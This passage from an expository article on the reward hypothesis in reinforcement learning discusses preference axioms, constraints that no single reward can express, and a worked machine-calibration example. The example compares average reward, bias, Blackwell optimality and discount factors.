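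It therefore has the same gaps. In the Denardo–Miller example, where the streams are 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., the difference between the running totals keeps changing sign if c is between 0 and 2, so the two policies are not comparable. The completeness axiom doesn't prevent this, since it applies to finite histories and the policies are comparable at every n. Bowling and colleagues describe their assumption as one simple way to handle endless sequences and mention Pitis's horizon continuity as an alternative.

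The paper also shows that its criterion agrees with two familiar ones, average reward and bias, where those are decisive. A policy with a higher average reward is better. If the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias is better, provided that both biases exist as ordinary limits. In the Denardo–Miller example the biases exist only as limits of averages, so the result about bias doesn't apply.

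Ranking finite histories by their average reward would violate the fifth axiom. A single step worth 1 has a higher average than three steps worth 0.9 each. Adding a step worth 0 to each history changes the averages to 0.5 and 0.675, which reverses the ranking. This problem doesn't arise when comparing policies, because the histories have the same length, so the one with the higher average also has the higher total.

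### Goals that one reward cannot express

A limit on a second quantity, such as accidents, can violate independence. For example, a delivery service might want to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that its expected safety score is at least 0.

| Plan | Deliveries | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The service prefers A to B because B breaks the safety rule. But tossing a coin between B and C gives an average of 1.5 deliveries and an average score of 0, which is allowed, while tossing a coin between A and C gives no deliveries. Mixing each plan with C therefore reverses the preference, so no single reward can represent these preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the hypothesis does not cover constraints of this kind.

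Goals that depend on how actions in different states relate to each other can violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. One such task is to choose different actions in two states, regardless of which action is chosen in which state. The right action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first. The designer can solve this by including the earlier action in the state.

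Completeness is harder to work around. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values are incomparable. Many of the criteria for welfare imply that some endless futures are incomparable, and a reward that gives every future a number can't express that view.

### A task with a costly start-up

Suppose an agent runs a machine with no planned end. At each step, it can work, which gives a reward of 1, or calibrate the machine, which gives a reward of −10. Every step after calibration gives a reward of 1.2.

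| | Never calibrate | Calibrate at once | Work for 100 steps, then calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias | 0 | −11.2 | −31.2 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 12.8 | 19.96 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 108.8 | 103.2 |

An agent that calibrates has a higher average reward than one that never does, no matter when it calibrates. An agent that calibrates with a probability of one in a million at each step also has an average of 1.2, although it works for about a million steps first.

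Bias determines when to calibrate, because each step of delay lowers it by 0.2. But comparing biases is meaningful only among policies with the same average reward. Never calibrating has the highest bias in the table because each policy's bias is measured against its own average, and that policy's average is lower. The designer therefore has to select for the highest average first, and then for the highest bias among the policies that remain, which leads to calibrating at once.

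With a fixed discount factor γ, the best policy is to calibrate at once if γ is above 55/56, or about 0.982, and never to calibrate if γ is below that. After T steps, the total reward is 1.2T − 11.2 with immediate calibration and T without calibration, so calibrating breaks even at step 56. At the threshold value of γ, 1/(1 − γ) is also 56.

Averaging discounted values over each policy's long-run states, as in Naik and colleagues' identity, favours calibration at every γ. At γ = 0.95, the average is 24 for calibrating at once and 20 for never calibrating. The average excludes the reward lost to calibration because the agent never returns to the uncalibrated state. If calibration wore off after L steps of work, that loss would recur and reduce the average reward, so regular calibration would be worthwhile only if L was more than 55.

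The designer therefore has to specify how long the machine will run. If it will shut down at a known date before step 56, the agent should never calibrate. If it has a fixed chance of breaking down permanently after each step, γ is the probability that it survives the step, which the designer can estimate from data. The agent should calibrate if the risk is 1% per step, but not if it is 5%. If the machine has no foreseeable end, the designer can look for the policies with the highest average reward and, among those, choose one with the highest bias.

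The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the designer divides each step into two half-steps, each with half the reward, positive or negative, but leaves γ at 0.99. Never calibrating is now worth 50 and calibrating at once about 48.9, so the agent stops calibrating although nothing about the machine has changed. To keep the original preference, the designer has to raise γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995.

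A designer may also need a rule for the order of losses. Suppose the agent can spread calibration over two steps, with a reward of −4.4 at each, instead of receiving −10 and then 1.2. Both options total −8.8 and lead to the same later rewards, so they have the same average and bias. Any discount factor γ below 1 favours spreading the loss, by 5.6 × (1 − γ). A designer with no preference about timing need only compare average and bias, while one who prefers later losses can require a Blackwell-optimal policy.
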